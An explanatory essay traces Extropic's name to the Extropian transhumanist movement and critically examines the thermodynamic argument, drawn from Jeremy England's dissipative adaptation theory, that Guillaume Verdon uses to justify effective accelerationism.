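# Where Extropic's name and thermodynamic worldview come from

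## Entropy, extropy and the Extropian movement

Extropic is an American company that designs artificial intelligence chips that use random thermal noise instead of suppressing it. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, formerly a quantum computing engineer at Google, founded it in 2022 and was still its chief executive in April 2026, when he took part in a16z's debate *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). Verdon writes on X as "Beff Jezos". Under that name he announced the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc, in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023, Forbes identified him as the man behind the account. The movement's adherents want technology, above all AI, to advance faster, and Fortune (2023) reported their view that pushing progress "at nearly any cost" is the only ethical course. The company's name is the adjective form of "extropy", a word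 that a small group of futurists in California adopted in 1988 as the opposite of entropy.

### Entropy, free energy and local order

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what an observer knows about it. An observer can read the temperature, pressure and volume of a box of gas, but an astronomical number of combinations of molecular positions and velocities would give the same readings. If that number is W, and all the arrangements are equally likely, the entropy is S = k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The logarithm makes entropies add, so two boxes side by side, which have W₁ × W₂ joint arrangements, have an entropy of S₁ + S₂.

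According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, does not decrease on average. This is mostly because some states can be arranged in far more ways than others. If a gas fills the left half of a box and someone removes the partition, far more arrangements have the molecules spread over both halves than crowded into one. The molecules could all return to the left half, but for a hundred molecules, the chance of finding them there at any given moment is about one in 10³⁰, and a real box holds vastly more. The qualifier "on average" matters only for very small systems, where entropy does sometimes decrease briefly.

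The second law concerns total entropy, so order can grow in one place if disorder grows by at least as much somewhere else. Suppose the inside of a refrigerator is at 275 kelvin (2 °C), the kitchen is at 295 kelvin (22 °C), and the machine pumps 1,000 joules of heat out of the food. Heat Q leaving a body at temperature T carries away entropy Q/T, so the food loses 1,000/275, or about 3.6 joules per kelvin. If the motor uses 400 joules of electricity, all 1,400 joules end up as heat in the kitchen, whose entropy rises by 1,400/295, or about 4.7 joules per kelvin. Total entropy therefore rises by about 1.1 joules per kelvin. No refrigerator could do this job with less than about 73 joules of electricity, because total entropy would then fall.

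A living cell does much the same with chemistry. It lowers its own entropy by building proteins and membranes, and offsets this decrease by breaking down sugar and giving off heat and carbon dioxide. Life and cities therefore break no law of physics. The second law allows such local order but does not by itself imply that any will appear, so deriving the growth of civilization from thermodynamics requires some further principle.

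The refrigerator takes free energy from the socket, and the cell takes it from sugar. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work, and it gets used up even though total energy is conserved. At a constant temperature T, it is F = E − TS, where E is the total energy and S is the entropy. The sea holds an enormous amount of heat, but a ship cannot run its engine just by cooling the water around it, because the heat has nothing colder nearby to flow into.

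The Boltzmann distribution also matters for both the worldview and the chips. It says that when a small system is in equilibrium with surroundings at temperature T, the probability of finding it in a particular state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). A state whose energy is higher by kT (about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature) is 37% as likely as the lower one, and a state higher by 10kT is about 22,000 times less likely. If W different states share the same energy, their combined probability is proportional to W exp(−E/kT). Since W = exp(S/k), this equals exp(−F/kT), where F is the free energy. The most likely condition at equilibrium is therefore the one with the lowest free energy, a compromise between having little energy and having many arrangements. Ice melts when warmed because the molecules in liquid water, though they have more energy, can be arranged in far more ways,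 and the number of arrangements matters more as the temperature rises.

None of this describes living things, which are not at equilibrium. Verdon makes this point in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), saying that people are not "a soup of particles at equilibrium" but sustain themselves by acquiring and consuming free energy.

### How the word "extropy" arose

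Tom Bell, who then wrote as T.0. Morrow, coined "extropy". In a message to fellow enthusiasts, *Original inspiration for 'extropy'?*, Morrow (1996) recalled that he had been reading Spinoza at the end of 1987. On 10 January 1988 he was playing in his journal with standard physics equations, replacing grams with bits. Density is measured in grams per cubic metre, so he thought bits per cubic metre might define "resolution". By the next day he had reached entropy, which led him to "extropy".

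The game's final substitution, which ended at entropy, has a technical basis, so Bell's route could have led to a measurable quantity. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory measures missing information with the same formula that physicists use for entropy, apart from a constant. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

Max More, a philosopher who had come from Oxford to California for a doctorate, defined extropy as how much "intelligence, functional order, vitality, energy, life, experience" an organism or organization has, together with its ability and drive to improve and grow. José Luis Cordeiro, a former director of the Extropians' institute, reproduces this definition in *The Principles of Extropy*. He adds that the word is a metaphor for the opposite of entropy and has no rigorous definition in science or philosophy.

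The qualities in More's list have no common unit, and there is no rule for weighing vitality against functional order, so nobody can determine whether a given city has more extropy than a given forest, or by how much. Defining extropy as negative entropy wouldn't help. A flawless diamond cooled close to absolute zero has almost no entropy, so by that measure it is more orderly than anything alive, yet it has no intelligence or drive to improve. The qualities More cared about also contribute very little to physical entropy. A trillion bits of text, roughly a decent library, correspond to about 10⁻¹¹ joules per kelvin, while warming one gram of water by one degree changes its entropy by more than a billion times as much.

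Extropy is therefore different from the "negative entropy" on which organisms feed in Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944), though the two are easy to confuse. Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, literally meant entropy with the sign reversed, which is measured in joules per kelvin. He added in a note that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing for physicists. An experimenter can measure how much negative entropy a mouse takes in, but no such experiment exists for extropy.

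Bell acknowledged that others had come up with the word before him. He had since learned that J. Neil Schulman's science fiction novel *The Rainbow Cadenza* (1983) uses "extropic" for the ascending scale of colours in an imaginary art of coloured light, and he believed that someone else had used "extropy" in an information-theoretic context. He called it "a pretty obvious derivation". Cordeiro lists other uses in a 1967 academic volume on cryogenics, a 1978 one on cybernetics, and Diane Duane's *Star Trek* novel *The Wounded Sky* (1983), which he credits with first attaching the word to a transhuman destiny for humanity. Several people seem to have coined the word independently.

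### The movement

More and Bell used the word as the title of a magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. Prisco recounts in *A conversation with Max More* that More started it to organize ideas about life extension, space and intelligence. The two men founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to Cordeiro, and its email list followed in 1991. The board closed the institute in 2006 because it considered the mission essentially complete.

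The Extropians were transhumanists, who held that people can and should use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In the early 1990s, More condensed this outlook into five principles. Boundless Expansion meant increasing intelligence, life and room without limit, on Earth and beyond it. Self-Transformation applied the same ambition to one's own mind and body. Dynamic Optimism meant confidence that leads to action, and Intelligent Technology meant tools that overcome biological limits. Spontaneous Order meant trusting arrangements that grow out of many people's free choices, as market prices do, over those that a central authority designs. The Extropians shared this last idea with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

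More kept revising the principles. By the 2003 version, which Cordeiro reprints, he had replaced Boundless Expansion with Perpetual Progress and Spontaneous Order with Open Society, which still meant opposing authoritarian control but now also meant supporting the rule of law, democracy and decentralized power. He had also added Self-Direction and Rational Thinking. The early list, with its principles of expansion and unplanned order, sounds most like e/acc.

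The email list probably had more influence later than the principles did. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) quotes Anders Sandberg, a futurist who took part, who remembered the list as a meeting place for "bright, bickering types discussing the long-run future". Other participants included the digital money pioneers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, and the economist Robin Hanson. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide public, also took part, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Members were debating AI and human extinction by 1996. At that time Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, and he changed his mind only in the early 2000s.

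So even if e/acc descends from the Extropians, that does not set it apart from its opponents. The people Verdon calls "doomers" have a better-documented claim to that descent. *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a critical article in Truthdig, goes further and calls the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists hope for "more or less identical". Effective altruism, whose name e/acc plays on, is the movement for doing the most good possible, and many of its members worry about AI. The comparison is close to right about the two camps' long-term hopes, though it seems overstated as an account of what they would have governments do next year.

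### Extropians and accelerationists compared

Verdon laid out the physics behind e/acc in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which shares several ideas with the Extropian principles. He wants civilization to spread beyond the solar system, since "most free energy lies outwards". He treats capitalism as a form of intelligence that finds and uses resources no planner could find. He distrusts planners because their models are too simple, society is too chaotic to steer, information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top spreads to everything below. This is the Extropian principle of Spontaneous Order in engineering terms. Verdon also shares the Extropians' optimism. He told Fridman that pessimism about the future makes a bad future likelier, and that he had set out to engineer "a movement of viral optimism". More had asked for much the same thing thirty years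 before.

Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an Extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church that e/acc gives him "similar vibes" to the older movement, and that it is really about everything the old mailing lists discussed, from nanotechnology to mind uploading. He was less enthusiastic about the physics, and thought that explaining life and consciousness might require undiscovered laws.

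Extropianism and e/acc are closer in mood than in their foundations. The Extropians offered a set of values and used entropy as a metaphor. Verdon makes a statistical claim about nature, discussed later, and wants a number to go with it. He told Fridman that e/acc measures the progress of civilization in physical energy because energy is objective and hard to game. More's extropy is not a physical measure of this kind.

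The two doctrines are also compatible, though their goals differ. Extropy is named as the opposite of entropy, while Verdon writes in his notes that the universe favours matter that turns free energy into more entropy. Both can hold because order can increase in one place while total entropy rises. A refrigerator keeps its inside orderly while heating the kitchen, and a larger one heats it more. But producing entropy doesn't always create order, since a forest fire produces it very quickly and leaves very little that More would have called extropy.

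Verdon and More clearly differ on death. The first of More's 2003 principles includes "an open-ended lifespan", and More has spent decades promoting cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. When Fridman asked Verdon whether he would want to be immortal, Verdon said no: "I am for death." One of his two reasons came from physics. Verdon subscribes to a theory of the origin of life called dissipative adaptation, and he drew his conclusion from its name: "Dissipation is important, death is important." This is little more than a play on words, because an organism dissipates, turning absorbed work into heat, for as long as it lives and largely stops when it dies.

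Verdon's other reason is better and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He said that a king who never died would be a problem, as would a corporation that kept its monopoly forever, because systems need turnover to adapt. An Extropian could reply that elections, bankruptcy and retirement provide turnover without anyone having to die. In practice, Verdon and the Extropians differ less than the slogan suggests, because he also wants people to live longer, reasoning that a more complex world takes longer to learn.

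The other declared difference, over the human form, holds up less well, because transhumanists were never committed to biology either. Verdon's notes claim that e/acc, in contrast to transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They describe the Beff Jezos wing as post-humanist because it holds that intelligence will have to move into a non-biological form to reach the stars. A post from his account, quoted in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), mocks rivals for building a god "in the human image". But the Extropians discussed uploading minds into computers for years, and their principles call for removing biological limits.

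More and Verdon differ on how much the survival of individuals matters. More's principles are about individuals who direct and transform themselves and want to live to enjoy the results. Verdon is concerned with the system. He expects people to merge with AI and benefit from it, but he said that he himself is not "an optimum that needs to stick around forever".

On 2 November 2024, More announced in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, that he had just written an essay on e/acc, and the Lifeboat Foundation reposted his summary. He traces the movement to "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and to several writers on the singularity, the idea of a runaway takeoff in machine intelligence. He corrects the contrast e/acc draws with transhumanism and criticises its injunction to follow the will of the universe. He still judges e/acc "more right than wrong", and proposes his own version,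 "long/acc", which would accelerate longevity research. He has since sounded less like an accelerationist about timing. Prisco found that he doubted large language models would soon lead to superintelligence or solve ageing, and that he tended to expect new technology to spread slowly.

### Where the company got its name

A search found no statement from Verdon or Extropic about why they chose the name, though one may well exist. S³'s filmed interview *S3-41 Extropic CEO Guillaume Verdon* has a four-minute chapter titled "Why Extropic?", which could be about the name or the reasons for starting the firm.

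Without such a statement, the link to the Extropians is an inference from the word and the shared ideas, and neither is conclusive. The word is easy to reinvent, as its history shows. Verdon is a physicist whose company wants a kind of computing in which "noise is an asset rather than a liability" (Extropic, 2023), so he had good reason to think about entropy and its opposite. He could have picked up the ideas secondhand, since former Extropians and their readers have shaped how Silicon Valley talks about the future for thirty years. The 2022 notes name other influences: Jeremy England for the physics, the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem on natural selection, and the philosopher Nick Land for the view of capitalism as intelligence. They mention neither More nor Bell, which is consistent with More's complaint that the roots are unacknowledged, but equally consistent with Verdon never having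 read *Extropy*.

Still, he knew enough about transhumanism in 2022 to define his movement against it, so it would be a little surprising if he had never come across the Extropians. He more likely borrowed from them consciously.

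## Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon takes his physics from Jeremy England. In 2013, while a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, England published a paper on the thermodynamics of self-replication. It drew wide attention because he thought it was relevant to the origin of life. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017), he had said that the existence of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill". He set out his general hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, in 2015 and later wrote a popular book on the subject, *Every Life Is on Fire* (2020).

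England wanted a counterpart to the Boltzmann distribution for matter continuously driven by an outside energy source, as sunlight drives the chemistry of a leaf. At equilibrium, an arrangement's energy alone determines its relative probability. In driven matter, the probability also depends on how the energy source acted on the matter as it reached that arrangement. The chemist Ilya Prigogine had worked on this problem decades earlier and found that systems close to equilibrium settle into the steady state that produces entropy most slowly. But that rule generally fails for strongly driven systems, including living ones.

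England hypothesizes that matter driven by an external energy source tends, under certain conditions, towards arrangements it reached while absorbing and dissipating work unusually reliably. The proposed mechanism is more general than natural selection because it does not require anything in the system to copy itself.

### The Crooks theorem

The theory starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in 1999. Imagine filming every particle in a system as it moves from one arrangement to another, then running the film backwards. Newton's laws allow both films, but they are not equally likely. Their probabilities are related by

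P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings on the forward path, T is the temperature of those surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The reversed path begins where the forward one ended, with every velocity flipped and the drive also running backwards.

If a molecule releases 5 kT of heat as it changes shape, the change is e⁵, or about 148, times more likely than its reversal. A book that falls to the floor releases a few joules, which is more than 10²⁰ kT, so nobody ever sees a book absorb heat from the floor and rise back to the shelf. The theorem holds however strong the drive is, which makes it useful far from equilibrium.

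However, it compares a path only with its own reversal. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) points out that a path can be much more likely than its reversal without being more likely than a different path from the same starting point. Predicting what matter will turn into requires comparing different paths from the same starting point.

### The odds of two outcomes

Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, derived that comparison. Suppose a system can go from one starting arrangement to outcome A or outcome B in a fixed time. Adding up Crooks's relation over all the paths to A gives

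R(A) = P(A) × ⟨exp(−Q/kT)⟩.

P(A) is the probability of ending in A. R(A) is the probability that a system starting in A, with velocities and drive reversed, gets back to the start in the same time. The angle brackets mean an average over the paths that end in A, weighted by how often the system takes them. The heat Q equals the work W that the system absorbs from the drive, minus any increase in the system's own energy. Substituting this, repeating the step for B and dividing one result by the other gives the formula, which Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, write in an equivalent form:

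P(A)/P(B) = exp(−[E(A) − E(B)]/kT) × [R(A)/R(B)] × [M(B)/M(A)].

E is the energy of each outcome, and M is the average of exp(−W/kT) over the paths that lead to it.

The energy factor is the ordinary Boltzmann factor. The ratio of the R terms measures kinetic accessibility, because a low barrier between two arrangements makes it easier to move in both directions, so an outcome that is easy to return from is usually easy to reach. The ratio of the M terms is the new part. M(A) is small if nearly every path to A absorbs a lot of work, and a small M(A) raises the odds of A.

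Suppose two outcomes, A and B, have the same energy and are equally accessible. If every path to A dissipates 5 kT of work and every path to B dissipates 2 kT, the odds of A over B are e⁵/e² = e³, so A is about 20 times likelier. If A were instead a hundred times less accessible than B, the odds would be 20/100, and B would be five times likelier even though it dissipates less.

Suppose every path to A dissipates 5 kT again, while paths to B dissipate 10 kT nine times in ten and nothing otherwise. Paths to B then dissipate 9 kT on average. M(A) is e⁻⁵, or 0.0067, and M(B) is 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1, or 0.1000. Dividing M(B) by M(A) gives odds of about 15 to 1 in favour of A, the outcome with less dissipation on average. If every path to B dissipated 9 kT, the odds would be about 55 to 1 in favour of B.

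The paths that release no heat cause this, because the system can travel them equally easily in either direction. They account for a tenth of the trips to B and almost all the trips back, so the system is only ten times as likely to reach B as to return from it, compared with 148 times for A. Even if only one trip to B in a hundred released no heat, the ratio for A would still be about one and a half times the ratio for B.

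Perunov and colleagues express this as a trade-off between average dissipation, which makes an outcome more likely, and fluctuations around that average, which make it less likely. In the example, A scores 5 with no penalty for fluctuations, while B scores 9 minus a penalty of 6.7, or 2.3. They conclude that maximizing average dissipation does not predict where a system will go. Their full formula covers outcomes that each include many microscopic arrangements. It also gives more weight to outcomes with more arrangements, so the ordinary tendency towards disorder remains.

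They illustrate the mechanism with a particle in the middle of three states in a row, with equal barriers on either side. An outside drive raises and lowers the left-hand state together with its barrier, so returning to the middle is equally hard from either side. The particle jumps left mostly when that barrier is low. The left-hand state is low at the same moments, so the energy the drive supplied to help the particle over the barrier escapes as heat when it lands and is no longer available for the trip back. With barriers 10 kT high, their equations give about 27 jumps to the left for each jump to the right.

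### From the formula to the hypothesis

The formula is exact but hard to use for prediction. Perunov and colleagues admit that computing the return probabilities requires complete knowledge of how the system moves between states, and that with such knowledge one might as well simulate the whole system. The average over paths can also depend on events too rare to observe. They handle these events by averaging only over likely paths and changing the return probabilities to match, but they still have to know those probabilities.

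To get from the formula to a general tendency, England assumes that the other factors often cancel. A large collection of particles has a vast number of possible arrangements, so he expects many of them to be equally accessible from any given start and to differ mainly in how they absorb work. The likely arrangements among these would then have a history of absorbing work reliably. He called this a speculative hypothesis that needed testing in particular systems, which seems right, since the Crooks theorem doesn't imply it.

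His other caveat in 2015, which matters more for what came later, was that a history of absorbing work does not guarantee a continuing ability to absorb it. A singer's note can transfer energy to a goblet until it shatters, and the shards then hardly respond to the note. England therefore denied that dissipation rates must always increase over time. Close to equilibrium, his account even agrees with Prigogine's that the system produces extra entropy on the way to its steady state and then settles at the minimum rate.

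### Simulations and robot swarms

England found some encouragement in earlier experiments by other groups. In one, 40 conducting beads in oil under a high voltage gathered into branching structures that carried current better, and the rate of dissipation generally rose as the structures formed. In another, silver nanoparticles assembled under laser light into clumps whose optical resonance had shifted towards the laser's wavelength. Neither experiment separated the effect of work absorption from that of accessibility.

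In 2017 his group published two simulations. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England simulated particles that jostled, formed and broke bonds, and were driven by a force that oscillated at a fixed frequency. The particles came to form structures that resonated at that frequency, and the extra work these structures absorbed was key to keeping them stable. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts.

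Horowitz and England (2017), in *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment*, simulated 25 chemicals with random reactions between them, and gave strong external forcing only to rare combinations of concentrations. According to Quanta Magazine, many runs settled into equilibrium, but the networks reached states in the 99th percentile of possible forcing four times more often than chance would suggest. The statistical physicist Michael Lässig called it a pioneering study, though of one set of rules in a fairly small system. England said that such structure was not guaranteed to appear.

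In the group's later paper *Low rattling* (2021), Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues, with England as senior researcher, replaced the work absorbed over a system's history with a different predictor, "rattling" (R). This is the randomness of the motion that a drive causes when the system is in a given configuration. They estimated it by watching the system briefly from that configuration, calculating the covariance matrix of its movements (how much each coordinate varies, and how they vary together), and taking half the logarithm of the matrix's determinant. The configuration's predicted long-run probability is proportional to exp(−γR), where γ is a constant of order 1 that depends on the system. If γ is 1, a configuration whose rattling is lower by 3 is about 20 times more likely.

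The idea comes from how particles behave in an unevenly heated fluid. They collect in the cold spots because they jiggle less there and so take longer to leave. Similarly, a driven system should get trapped in configurations that respond to the drive with little random motion.

Chvykov and colleagues tested this with small robots, each made of three links 5.2 centimetres long and joined by two motorized hinges. A robot could flap its arms but travelled only when others pushed or pulled it. Three of them inside a ring settled into a few regular "dances". Over 99% of the probability was in 0.1% of the accessible configurations, and these had the lowest rattling. Two different patterns of arm movement produced largely different dances, and switching at random between the patterns left only the dances common to both, as the theory predicted. Adding random arm movements made the order disappear.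 The relation between rattling and probability also held in a simulation of 15 robots.

This is stronger evidence than the 2017 simulations, because short local measurements predicted the long-run behaviour of a physical system. But the theory assumes dynamics messy enough to pass for random, and the relation may fail if the energies of different configurations vary about as much as their rattling does. The evidence also supports a different claim from the original one, because a configuration with low rattling doesn't have to absorb more work than other configurations. Its rattling can be low because it turns the drive's energy into regular motion, or because the forces on it cancel and it barely responds.

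### Criticism of the theory

Several critics have objected to linking dissipation with success. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, cite England among those who emphasize entropy production, and offer three biological models in which more of it can worsen performance. One is kinesin, a protein that carries cargo inside cells and is fueled by the molecule ATP. As the ATP concentration in the model rose from 1 to 10 millimolar, dissipation kept rising, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. A model of a biological clock kept the most regular time at an intermediate level of dissipation. In a model of how cells adjust to a stimulus, accuracy had no general correlation with dissipation.

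These examples show how well a mechanism works once it exists, so they don't refute England's formula, which is about which arrangements form. But they do weaken any claim that more dissipation means better life.

Mandal, Sen and Astumian (2022) address the hypothesis more directly in *Kinetic asymmetry versus dissipation in the evolution of chemical systems*. They modelled an enzyme drifting in a channel, with the substance it consumes plentiful at one end and the substance it makes plentiful at the other. In the case they use to compare kinetic asymmetry and dissipation as explanations, dissipation is zero in the middle and rises towards both ends. If dissipation guided the enzyme, the enzyme should gather at both ends, but in the model it gathers at only one. Which end depends on how quickly the enzyme releases each substance and whether it diffuses faster when bound or free.

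They say England claims that systems adapt to maximize dissipation, which is a stronger claim than he and his co-authors made. But their example is still a difficulty for his theory, because kinetics determines the outcome and does not cancel out. If that is typical of chemistry, the formula is still true, but the tendency England hoped to derive from it matters little.

Biologists and chemists objected more broadly that life involves much more than dissipation. Sara Walker, an origin-of-life researcher, told Quanta Magazine that England's account was "necessary but not sufficient", since Jupiter's Great Red Spot is also a long-lived dissipative structure and does not process information as organisms do. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England as an undergraduate, dismissed claims about biology as "pure and shameless speculations". England replied that he didn't claim to know where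 life came from, and was suggesting only that early life may have got some of its structure without natural selection, which then improved on it.

Work from 2026 does not settle the matter. Goettems and colleagues derived an expression relating a driven quantum particle's chance of tunneling between two wells to the work done by the drive. They warn that strong driving may hold the particle in the higher-energy well without any clear increase in the energy absorbed. They also review an earlier quantum model at absolute zero in which the probability of a transition rises in proportion to the absorbed work rather than exponentially. *Hierarchical Autocatalytic Systems as a Bridge between Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), a numerical study of chemical networks, cites Kolchinsky's argument that no universal relation connects dissipation to how fast replicators grow and decay. That argument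 counts against strong readings of England's 2013 paper, which derived a minimum thermodynamic requirement for replication.

### The version in Verdon's notes

Verdon condenses this into one sentence of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, writing that dissipative adaptation "tells us that the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. He derives this from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a phrase that combines the names of separate results. Crooks proved a fluctuation theorem, and Chris Jarzynski proved a related equality. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems at or near equilibrium.

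The word "exponentially" has a real basis, since dissipated work enters the formula through an exponential. But the advantage applies only between outcomes that match in energy, accessibility and number of microscopic arrangements, and Verdon mentions none of these conditions. In the example above, a hundredfold difference in accessibility reversed a 20-to-1 advantage, and real barriers between chemical arrangements often differ by far more. He also leaves out reliability. An outcome that dissipates more on average can easily be less likely if it doesn't do so reliably.

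The formula also covers only the work absorbed on the way to an outcome, while Verdon writes of matter that has become better at capturing energy, which suggests that it will keep doing so. England's goblet is a counterexample to that. The formula applies to a system that starts from a given arrangement, under a given drive, for a limited time, in surroundings at a fixed temperature. It doesn't describe the universe as a whole, which has no surroundings and nothing outside to drive it.

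Verdon then argues that life replicates because more consumers of free energy are "more optimal" thermodynamically. England had encouraged this reading in 2014 when he remarked that making copies of yourself is a great way of dissipating more. But his 2013 result sets a minimum on how much replication must dissipate, which doesn't imply that dissipating more leads to replication. Perunov and colleagues likewise note that much of a driven system's heat can come from cycles that don't bring it to a new state.

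The notes date from 2022, a year after the robot experiments, but they draw on the older version of the theory and don't mention rattling. The newer version would have helped Verdon less, because under it a configuration can last simply by being hard to disturb.

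## From thermodynamics to the growth of civilization

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon gets from England's theory to capitalism in ten bullet points. He filled in more of the argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 and in The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript* (2025), an interview with a group that promotes the ideas of Ayn Rand. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

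1. Arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and dissipate more heat are exponentially likelier than others.
2. Life, intelligence, companies, markets and civilizations are all arrangements of this kind, and the same selection shapes them.
3. Larger civilizations are therefore likelier, and less likely to die out.
4. What this process favours is good, and people should help it along.

Verdon concludes that civilization should accelerate and that energy use is the right measure of its progress. He measures that progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by the power they use. England's work supports the opening premise less than Verdon thinks, but even if that premise were true, he would still need to defend the rest of the argument.

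### From particles to economies

The notes treat each level of organization as a special case of the one below. Evolution is dissipative adaptation applied to things that replicate, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Following Nick Land, Verdon treats capitalism as a form of intelligence, and he says it sends resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization. By 2025 he was calling the whole process "thermodynamic selection", with fitness measured by the heat a system has dissipated.

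He offers no derivation of this. To apply England's formula to two companies, someone would have to specify which microscopic arrangements count as each company, how much work every path to them absorbs, and how easily each could revert to its starting point. Nobody knows how to do that. The claim also looks wrong. An aluminium smelter uses thousands of times more energy than a law firm but doesn't drive law firms out of business. Markets select for profit, and energy is a cost, so if two smelters make the same metal, the one that uses less electricity has the advantage.

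The notes also use Ronald Fisher's theorem, which they state as a rule that average fitness changes in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose two companies are the same size, and one grows at 2% a year and the other at 6%. Average growth is 4% and the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004, so the average rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster company makes up more of the total. Verdon infers that heavy regulation slows adaptation by making everyone more alike.

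This is a reasonable argument for letting companies experiment, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. But fitness in the theorem just means growth, so a company that grows by dumping its waste in a river counts as fitter, regardless of the effect on people downstream.

Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, come closer to supplying the missing physics. They defend a proposed law under which a driven system takes whichever available path produces entropy fastest. To test it, they suspended silver flakes in alcohol, wired two vials of the mixture in parallel, and put one resistor in series with the pair to limit the total current. The voltage made the flakes link into conducting chains. In 14 of the 15 runs they list, only one vial ended with a substantial current, about 98% of the maximum the circuit allowed. The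 other's current fell almost to zero, because a good conductor in one vial lowers the voltage across both.

They then extend the result to civilization by analogy. Animals dissipate energy mainly inside their bodies, while people do so mainly in power plants, factories and data centres, much as a well-developed silver chain produces little heat itself but causes a lot in the resistor. From this they conclude that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural". This conclusion goes far beyond an experiment on silver flakes in a vial. The circuit has a fixed voltage, so anything that lowers the resistance must increase the heat, and the experimenters could calculate the maximum in advance, whereas an economy has no equivalent of the fixed voltage and no known maximum.

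Han and colleagues concede that physicists do not widely accept the principle, partly because its supporters often fail to specify which system's entropy production they mean. The choice of system also matters for Verdon, because by the end of a typical run the winning chain was producing only about 2% of the heat, which is a poor result if fitness is the heat that a system itself dissipates.

The experiment also fits poorly with Verdon's politics. He considers concentrated control of AI one of the biggest dangers and trusts competition to prevent it, but competition in the experiment usually ended in monopoly. In the one run at 300 volts, when the supply was abundant, both vials kept their chains and together carried 98% of the maximum current, the same share as a single winner carried. Total entropy production therefore can't be used to tell a monopoly from a competitive market.

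Others have applied thermodynamics to civilization, with mixed results. *Thermodynamics of long-run economic innovation and growth* (2013) models civilization as a network that uses energy to add raw materials to itself while its existing parts decay. In this model, growth enables further growth, as Verdon would expect, but only when energy reserves are large, adding material takes little energy, and decay is slow. Dobruskin (2021), in *Thermodynamics approach to near future of civilization*, starts from Kardashev's measure and finds that civilization's development peaks, after which collapse is possible. These results seem to depend mostly on the assumptions each model adds to thermodynamics.

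### Size and survival

Verdon told The Atlas Society that the odds of a system fluctuating "back to zero" get much smaller as the system gets bigger. This is true of many populations. If members reproduce and die independently of each other, and each one's reproduction rate is 10% higher than its death rate, the chance that a population of n eventually dies out is (1/1.1)ⁿ, which is 39% for ten members and less than 0.01% for a hundred.

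This protection depends on the members' independence, but the worst threats to a civilization hit everyone at once. Growth can also create such threats, such as nuclear war, which nobody could have started in 1900. Han and colleagues allow for this when they predict that humanity will inevitably climb the scale if it survives an "entropy bottleneck", which they place at about the present. Their prediction doesn't cover whether humanity will survive it.

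*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) likewise calls growth a physical imperative, but grants that the rapid expansion of computing could overload the biosphere. Its proposed remedy is more AI, which is supposed to radically reduce the heat that the rest of civilization gives off. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that open systems evolve to maximize dissipation.

Verdon also wants to settle other planets, which would make disasters more independent of one another. But that is a reason to have more settlements, not to use more power. A civilization that uses 10¹³ watts on each of two planets has the same Kardashev rating as one that uses 2 × 10¹³ watts on a single planet, though it is probably much harder to wipe out.

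Treating civilizations as products of selection is also problematic. Thousands of companies can fail while the economy improves, because others take their place. But humanity has only one technological civilization, so no other could replace it if it failed.

### What is favoured and what is good

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc's core thesis is that thermodynamic adaptation produced us, and "that process is good and we should keep it going". The notes refer to following the "will of the universe". A post from his account, quoted by Reason, describes the movement as building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". He told Fridman that the religious language is partly playful, but the inference from what is likely to what is good is a serious part of the argument.

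It is also a well-known mistake. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what is do not, by themselves, imply what ought to be. When Fridman worried about reducing human life to an equation, Verdon replied that his was "just a statistical statement about the future", and compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether they believe in it or not. But engineers account for gravity when they design aeroplanes that stay up, and it gives them no reason to prefer falling. Every possible civilization obeys the second law, including one that stops growing, so obeying it can't be a reason to choose growth.

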